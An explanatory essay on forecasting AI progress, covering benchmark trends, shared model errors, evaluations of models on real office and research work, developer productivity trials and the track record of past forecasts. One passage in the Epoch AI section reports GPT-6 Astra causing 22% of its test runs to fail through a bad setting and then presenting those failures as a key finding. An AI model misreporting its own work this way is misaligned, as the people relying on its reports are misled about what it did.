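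The evaluation-design scores have still gone up. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar must be below the level at which models become useful, or the two findings would contradict each other. Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a rate of progress, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

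Judgment may lag because of how companies train models. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the improvement in coding and mathematics. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the successful attempts. This works well when the check is quick, accurate and takes few resources. The choice of a research direction is much harder to check, because it may take months of work to find out whether the choice was good, and even then experts may disagree.

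A human or an AI model can grade such work instead, but the grader's mistakes weaken the training. If an attempt earns 1 point when the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise, a perfect grader gives good attempts 1 point more than bad ones. A grader who is right 60% of the time accepts 60% of the good attempts and 40% of the bad ones, so good attempts earn only 0.2 points more on average. Training can still work with this small difference if there are enough attempts. A consistent bias is worse, because more training then teaches the model to satisfy the bias. METR's philosophy task is relevant here because a model that can't reliably tell a good argument from a bad one would make a poor grader for models learning to argue.

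This explanation predicts fast progress wherever answers are checkable, including in abilities that used to lag. ARC-AGI-3 fits, since a computer can score every game. Vision fits less well. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene has the exact depth of each object and could check millions of answers about depth, yet misjudged depth was the leading cause of failure for every model in *TuringSpace*. Something else must be holding vision back, perhaps the way models take in images or a lack of effort by developers, either of which could change quickly.

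Training on checkable answers might also improve judgment indirectly, if some of what a model learns from hard mathematics carries over to other work. The change in METR's ratings is compatible with this but isn't strong evidence for it, because companies also train on human feedback. Forecasters have a problem whichever view is right, because an ability that a computer can't check is hard to both train and measure. The long trend lines therefore come disproportionately from the abilities most likely to be improving fast.

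### When models come to resemble one another

If every company's models are heading for the same endpoint, they should become more alike, and some researchers have looked for signs of this inside the models. A neural network processes each sentence or picture as a long list of numbers, called a representation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks get better, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, because they regard text and images as different shadows of the same reality.

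"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so a model trained on more tasks has fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find a representation that works for all of their tasks. Training also tends to favor simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

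Researchers can't compare two lists of numbers directly, because the 50th number in one network has no particular relation to the 50th in another. They compare neighbors instead. Take a set of pictures with captions, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find the k items that each model places closest to item i. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are those two sets of neighbors, the similarity of the models is

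m = (1/N) × Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where N is the number of items. Suppose k is 3, and for a photo of a beach the vision model's nearest items are numbers 2, 5 and 9, while the language model's are 2, 5 and 7. They share two of three, so the beach contributes 0.67 to the average.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They scored how much two models' ten nearest neighbors for each item overlapped, which gives an expected score of about 0.01 for unrelated models. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, despite having learned from text alone. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

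Later work has supported a narrower version of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a system to translate one text model's representations into another's without any examples of matching pairs. That would be very difficult if the two sets of representations didn't have a similar shape. But both models had learned from text, so this doesn't test the more surprising claim about text and images.

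In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that some common measures score larger networks as more similar just because they are larger. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that nothing matched and used the remaining similarity as a baseline. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations then disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbors remained.

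In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues found that models agreed substantially less about which items are nearest neighbors when tested on millions of items instead of about a thousand. This makes sense because a larger set requires finer distinctions. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbors of a spaniel may be the other dogs, which any competent model will find. Among a million there will be hundreds of spaniels, so models have to agree about pose, lighting and background as well. They also found that the rise in agreement as language models got stronger didn't seem to continue in newer models. Models appear to share a coarse map of the world, but there is much less evidence that their detailed maps are converging.

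### The same wrong answers

Studies of models' errors bear more directly on forecasts, because they concern what models get wrong in practice. The obvious measure, how often two models agree, is misleading when both are good. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. A standard correction is

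κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version of this measure and finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the largest and most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

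More recent tests show some of the errors that models share. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models noticed what a single action did but failed to work out how the whole game worked. Both also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout and then played by the wrong rules. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgments with people's in published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. Both gave overconfident answers where people's judgments were more graded. *CogGym* concludes that switching to another company's model is unlikely to close the gap with people.

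### A common endpoint or a common origin

Similar right answers are weak evidence about where models are heading, because accurate models will give the same answer whenever only one is correct, just as any two good calculators give the same product for two numbers. Similar wrong answers need an explanation other than accuracy.

One possible explanation is that certain questions mislead everyone, or that the answer key is wrong. Comparing models with people helps rule this out, because if people made the same mistakes, the question would be the likely cause. In *CogGym*, the models resemble one another more than they resemble people, and Haznitrama and colleagues found that most models had trouble with different parts of a task than people did. That points to something the models have in common. Possible causes include overlapping training text from the internet, methods that companies copy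 from each other, and, for some models, training on the output of rivals. Mistaking an unknown game for Breakout, for example, is what one would expect from a system trained on a lot of text about Breakout.

The strongest evidence for a common endpoint would come from models that share neither data nor methods. The comparison of text with images is a step in that direction, but the two kinds of data aren't independent, because people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Scientific models offer another test. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. On structures like those in their training data, the better models had similar representations and the weak ones differed from one another, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. On very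 different structures, nearly all the models had similar representations, but only because they shared a limitation: their representations contained little information.

Similarity between models is therefore ambiguous without evidence that the ability in question is also improving. Even with that evidence, the models would be converging on a way of representing the world, which isn't the same as general intelligence. For example, two models could have identical, excellent representations of images and still forget each conversation as soon as it ended.

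Shared errors also affect how much a forecaster can learn from the number of companies working on a problem. If five companies each had an independent 30% chance of fixing long-term memory next year, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five used the same approach, and it worked either for all of them or for none, the chance would still be 30%.

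## Observations of models doing real work

The designer of a benchmark decides what each task is, supplies the materials and writes down what counts as success. Employees often have to do these things themselves, for example by finding out what a client wants, tracking down the right files and judging whether a draft is good enough to send. Models could therefore improve quickly on tests and slowly at the work those tests are supposed to represent. The most detailed evidence on whether this is happening comes from software development and AI research.

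### Tasks from Epoch AI's own office

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his job over to AI, and it failed every task he gave it. Later that year his colleagues widened the experiment to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each task had a grading rubric of things Epoch AI expects from its employees, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

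A test with an answer key might never reveal some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the output length of the models it was testing that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

Epoch AI published a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI.

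| Model | ECI | Average on Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's update added 8 points on the index and 17 on the work, while OpenAI's added about 5 on the index and none on the work. With so few tasks, a couple of results could account for much of this, since on a set of 11, a swing from 0 to 100% on one task moves the average by 9 points. But the difference fits what users have reported. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. A benchmark with exact instructions would hardly penalize that weakness.

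Hong also found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is a serious handicap, because a model that can't identify the better draft can't judge when to revise. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level on one task, analyzing a data center.

The models are slightly more capable than their lack of finished tasks suggests. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Leaving out what models can already do hides some of their progress, as it did with Google's exam.

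An average rubric score is also a poor guide to how close a model is to completing a task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65% per requirement it would complete the whole task about 1% of the time, at 82% about 14%, at 95% about 60% and at 99% about 90%. On these assumptions, models could improve for years while completing almost no tasks, and then take over many in quick succession. Real requirements differ in difficulty, however, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be earning points on the easier ones. For example, the models were good at suggesting research directions but bad at turning them into experiments someone could run. If the missing points all depend on judgment, the average could rise to 90% and stay there.

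### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI can watch its agents on tasks its researchers need done. In September 2026, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, grouping the tasks by how long a person would probably take and leaving out those whose outcome was uncertain. In November, OpenAI published an update that counted only success without human help. Between March and October, the estimated rate of such success rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

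Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

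Because success rates differ so much by task, a change in what researchers delegate can look like a change in ability. If a researcher who gave agents only inference code switched about two-fifths of the assignments to monitoring, the success rate would rise from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that the figures don't isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed what they assign.

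The bias can also go the other way. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and three-quarters of the work people give them is routine. The overall rate is 65%. Six months later the agents succeed at 90% and 30%, but people trust them with more, so three-quarters of the work is now difficult. The overall rate has dropped to 45%, although the agents got better at both kinds of task. OpenAI's September post gives some reason to suspect this bias, since it found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time.

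OpenAI's records also show that several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Traffic in a main internal support channel fell too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. These changes, which a benchmark could not measure, suggest that agents replaced some of the help people used to get from colleagues.

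Other records show limits on what agents contributed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the researchers who handled the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

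### Naam's argument about the pace

Ramez Naam thinks that figures like these discredit the benchmark trends. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart for a single period. He then uses ECI scores to estimate that the METR trend implies time horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as those task lengths.

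A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If horizons at work were growing as fast as METR's version 1.1 trend for models since 2023, they would reach any given length less than two years after the benchmark horizons did. Naam recognizes that exponential growth quickly makes up for gaps of this size. His more important claim is that horizons at work are growing much more slowly, so the gap is widening. He bases this claim on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October.

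One can check this roughly by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two published bands, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Unaided work at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.0 times |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
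| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling, horizons should have grown 3.8 times in those seven months. The 50% horizon grew somewhat less, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon was on pace to double in about a year and a half. The exact 80% values are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. They still support Naam's claim for the success rate he chose, though at 50% the growth on real work was much closer to the benchmark trend.

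The two horizons could diverge like this if many failures have little to do with how long a task is. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible instructions, and the tools that agents rely on sometimes break. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, an agent can reach 80% overall only by succeeding at 94% of the rest. On a curve as steep as the one for October, that makes the 80% horizon about eight times shorter. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for these failures and says his conclusions hardly depend on the size of the allowance. But the same failures would hold back growth, since a better model can't complete an impossible task. METR, by contrast, repairs confusing tasks in its suite or removes them.

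The units of time also differ. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a ten-hour METR task could be a one-hour task at OpenAI. This could explain up to a factor of 10 in the gap for OpenAI, leaving a factor of about 3. It wouldn't explain a difference in growth unless the experts' advantage is larger on longer tasks.

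The two measures also count success differently. On a METR task, the model gets full instructions at the start and nobody steps in. A researcher at OpenAI can start with a vague request and clarify it later, and the November figures don't count that as unaided success even if one remark was enough. Judging by the September data on how often people stepped in, allowing help would have more than doubled the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. But the classifier may also overcount successes, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

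OpenAI's researchers are unusual users, too. They can use new models before the public can, and in October the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices. Few employers would spend that much, so agents could do worse elsewhere. But most companies' work is less specialized than building frontier models.

Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an employer can leave an agent alone with nine hours of ordinary work. His case for slow progress is weaker because it depends on a high success rate and on four months of data, over which the benchmark trend predicts only about one doubling. Midway through that period, OpenAI shut down part of its research infrastructure after a security incident and restored it with new restrictions, which may have made some of the agents' work harder.

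### Timing developers with and without AI

METR has tried to measure in randomized trials whether people get more done with AI, which Epoch AI's grades and OpenAI's success rates don't show. Experienced open-source developers list tasks they intend to do on their own projects, METR randomly decides whether AI is allowed for each task, and the developers record how long each one takes.

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, AI slowed developers down, which surprised many people, including the developers. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

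| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025 | Returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025 | New | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Each would have shown a 90% time saving, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so the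 hours they recorded were no longer a reliable measure of how long a task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much this selection matters. It adjusts the overall speed-up of 6% for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favor AI, and gets about 20%. The true figure is uncertain, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up. The effect had therefore probably reversed direction in less than a year, but nobody can calculate a reliable rate of improvement from the two trials.

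The first trial is also a reason to be cautious about surveys. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. They may well be right, but the developers in early 2025 were also confident, and their measured times showed they were wrong.

### Ability, adoption and output

Even perfect measurements of productivity would rise more slowly than ability. If AI speeds up a fraction f of someone's working time by a factor of s, their overall speed-up is

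overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

When f is one-half and AI makes that half ten times faster, the person works 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes it a hundred times faster, the person still works just under twice as fast. OpenAI expects something similar in its own research, where the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort. Productivity could therefore level off while models kept improving rapidly, then jump when models became able to do part of the other half.

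Usage can rise much faster than ability because people need time to discover what a new tool can do and to reorganize their work around it. OpenAI's researchers ran agents for 11 times as many hours in October as in May, while the agents' unaided success rates only doubled or nearly tripled over a slightly longer period. A forecaster who treated usage as a measure of capability could overestimate how much the agents had improved, because much of the growth may have come from researchers learning to use what the agents could already do.

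The gap between tests and work is therefore strong evidence against treating a model's benchmark score as a measure of how well it does a job. It is much weaker evidence that models are not improving at real work. OpenAI's success rates rose, METR's developers went from losing time to probably saving it, and Epoch AI gave models part of a task that its staff used to do. The pace of improvement remains uncertain, especially for work that has to be right nearly every time or that depends on judgment.

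Epoch AI's employee standard could help measure that pace. It specifies a target that doesn't depend on which models exist, and the rubric roughly measures how far a model is from it. To get a usable trend, Epoch AI would have to test each new generation on the same tasks with the same rubric, including tasks that earlier models had mastered.

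## How past forecasts and expert surveys have fared

Some forecasts made by extending AI trends can now be checked because their dates have passed. Forecasters use trends to predict later scores, such as 2026 scores from a line drawn in 2025, and to predict when AI will reach a milestone people care about, such as taking over a software engineer's job. Several forecasters have predicted the scores well but the milestones badly.

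### Forecasts of the next year's scores

In a backtest, researchers fit a trend to older data and compare its predictions with more recent data they held back. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* backtests the scale that became the ECI. The researchers fitted a straight line to the capabilities of models that had led the field at release between 2023 and autumn 2024 (the paper gives the cutoff as September in one place and October in another), then extended it by a year. The line was slightly too low, though the paper gives no figure for the error. They had deliberately picked the worst moment for such a forecast, just as reasoning models arrived, and every later record holder was a reasoning model. Adding the few models from before 2023 produced a slower trend and a larger error.

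The change of pace in 2024 suggests how far off a forecast can be when it assumes a steady rate. Measured progress rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, so a forecast that extended the slower rate for a year would have been 0.34 units too low, or about six months of progress at the faster rate.

The forecast they made in late 2025, of 0.55 units a year, can now be tested too. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, it implies a record of 166 to 170 ECI points by November 2026, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses to convert the units. The actual record was 174. The conversion is rough, but the forecast was again too low, by three to seven months of progress.

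People also predicted AI progress in 2025 fairly well. Around the start of that year, AI Digest asked people to forecast the best score AI would reach on each of five benchmarks by December, and Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses. One of the benchmarks, RE-Bench, covers open-ended machine learning problems, with human experts' performance set at 1. The other four test programming, hacking, basic computer use and advanced mathematics.

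| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

Some people answered before OpenAI announced o3, when three of the starting scores were lower. The median forecast was almost exact for two of the five benchmarks. Some people who underestimated Cybench had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, so part of their error came from misjudging the companies rather than the models.

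Respondents who expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well on this survey as those who expected it later, so accuracy about next year's scores did not indicate whose date was better. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmark gains reveal about how far away AGI is.

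Forecasts for 2026 have been much too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own predictions and those of LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions). He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most panelists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

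Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often split the difference between it and the older, slower one. He also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. His review came out in October, and that timing slightly exaggerates the pattern, because a year-end forecast that models have already beaten is certainly too low, while one that looks too high might still come true by December.

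### Two forecasts from early 2026

On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours, so her median implied a doubling time of just under six months. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote that month in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published in Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

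She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks than to the 12-hour estimate, which had a very wide confidence interval. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She found it hard to believe that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

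Nobody can fully score either guess yet. At the doubling time METR reported in November, about 3.6 months, a 12-hour time horizon in early February would grow to 24 hours by late May and 96 hours by the end of December. That is close to her revised guess and far outside her original range. She had also predicted a year-end ECI record of 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points higher than that in November.

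Cotra doubts that "100 hours" will mean much by then. A team can split most month-long projects into shorter pieces, so an agent that reliably handles two-week tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them up. A colleague of hers proposes measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. If models' time horizons, measured by how long one person would need, rise sharply for this reason, all the forecasts could be too low even if forecasters correctly judged how fast models improve at the pieces.

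Another forecaster predicted in February that the fast pace would not last. The forecaster argued that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing budgets, and that they could not keep multiplying it so quickly once it took up a large share. Growth would therefore start to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. METR's November figures show no sign of a slowdown, and its investigation at Anthropic found the opposite. The 2026 part of the forecast looks wrong, although the forecast covers another year and a doubling time fitted to several years of models would barely register a slowdown that began this autumn.

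Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another forecaster's surprise at the start of the year. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above his expectations. He raised his expectations, and Opus 4.6 still performed well above them. His experience matches Cotra's but adds little to it, since both were reacting largely to the same model.

### Consequences and arrival dates

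The AI Digest respondents predicted revenue and public concern less accurately than they predicted the scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains some of the miss, but Epoch AI estimates that the right one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, although most of them underestimated the models.

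Cotra also made the best-known forecast with a good trend but a doubtful date. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how fast the computation available for training would grow, allowing for better algorithms, and how much AGI would need. She estimated the amount needed by averaging five guesses, such as one based on the computing capacity of the human brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, computing power did drive progress much as she had assumed, and even the guesses about AGI seem reasonable so far. But her central date was in the 2050s, which is no longer plausible according to the post. Cotra had moved her date to 2040 by 2022.

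A small error in a growth rate can shift a forecast by many years when the target is far away. If AGI needed a trillion times as much effective computation as today's best model uses, it would be 30 years away if effective computation grew 2.5-fold a year, and 12 years away if it grew tenfold. Even so, nobody has observed Cotra's forecast fail. The blog compares it with newer forecasts, which mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s and could also be wrong.

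### The record of AI 2027

In April 2025, a research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of that year. Its many dated, checkable predictions make it unusually useful for assessing forecasts.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed their own forecasts in February. For each measure, they calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 100% means on schedule. Their overall estimate was about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July as more data came in. The last row of this table is from Todd.

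| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation for an AI company | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Top AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures. The time horizon prediction has two scores because the graph they published in 2025 contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model behind it. A strict grader would use the published graph, since that is what readers saw.

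The speedup that AI gives to AI research fell behind the forecast for a different reason. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had believed, a misjudgment similar to that of the developers in METR's first trial. Their estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 is about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's start.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from October 2025, found that models had nearly reached the AI 2027 scenario's August benchmark predictions by the end of September. It concluded that the scenario was running weeks rather than months behind schedule. But the scenario was only four months old in August, so a one-month delay means progress was 20% to 25% slower than predicted.

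Commenters thought the gap between predicted and actual progress was larger than the review found. The review credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% on SWE-bench Verified, a score that came from running many attempts in parallel and using another model to choose among them. It also compared a prediction about OSWorld with results from a corrected version of the test, on which one older model scored 8 points higher than on the original and another scored 7 points lower. One commenter calculated that progress was a third slower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, even counting the 82%, and almost 50% slower on the original OSWorld, but later conceded that the OSWorld gap was less clear.

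Another comment explains why events tend to happen later than a scenario like this predicts, even when its authors judge each step well. They built it largely by asking what was most likely to happen next. Suppose a step most likely takes three months but has a 20% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking nine. Five such steps would take 15 months if each took its most likely time, but the average total is 23 months, because delays can be much longer than time savings. The authors' median dates were later than 2027 when they published the scenario.

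Staff of the AI Futures Project also entered the AI Digest survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. These are good results, but they include only staff who agreed to have their names published. All three did worst on a benchmark where they had predicted too much progress.

### Four revisions in a year

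The group has changed its dates repeatedly, sometimes to earlier and sometimes to later. In the table below, an "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that such a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Target | Date |
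|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Around 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The December revision moved the dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and gives 2034 as the new forecast for superintelligence.

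In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates earlier again, citing faster measured growth in the time horizon and the results of new models. Kokotajlo also changed the target, lowering the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier, even if models improve no faster than before. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that an automated coder may not correspond to any finite time horizon, and they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

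The November revision was the most dramatic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason is METR's investigation at Anthropic, from which they infer that AI itself has sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. By this measure, progress is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the July review had put it at three-quarters of the scenario's pace.

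They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The evidence is a bigger concern. The figure of 1.7 comes from raising 2, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, to the power 0.8, its estimate of AI's share in that speed-up, and both estimates are uncertain. The same calculation gives only 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range for the speed-up and 2.4 at the top.

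Their methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but several share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. One keeps only the runs of their older model that match the 1.7 figure, another assumes the recent pace of progress will continue, and others rely on Anthropic's figures or on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. If METR's estimate is too high, more than one of these dates will be too early.

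### Surveys and the wording of the question

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on which question they are asked. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Sarma and colleagues report, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of all occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that outperformed humans at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues interpret full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. That would explain part of the gap if respondents read the question the same way, but 69 years seems too long for employers to put off using machines that do the work better.

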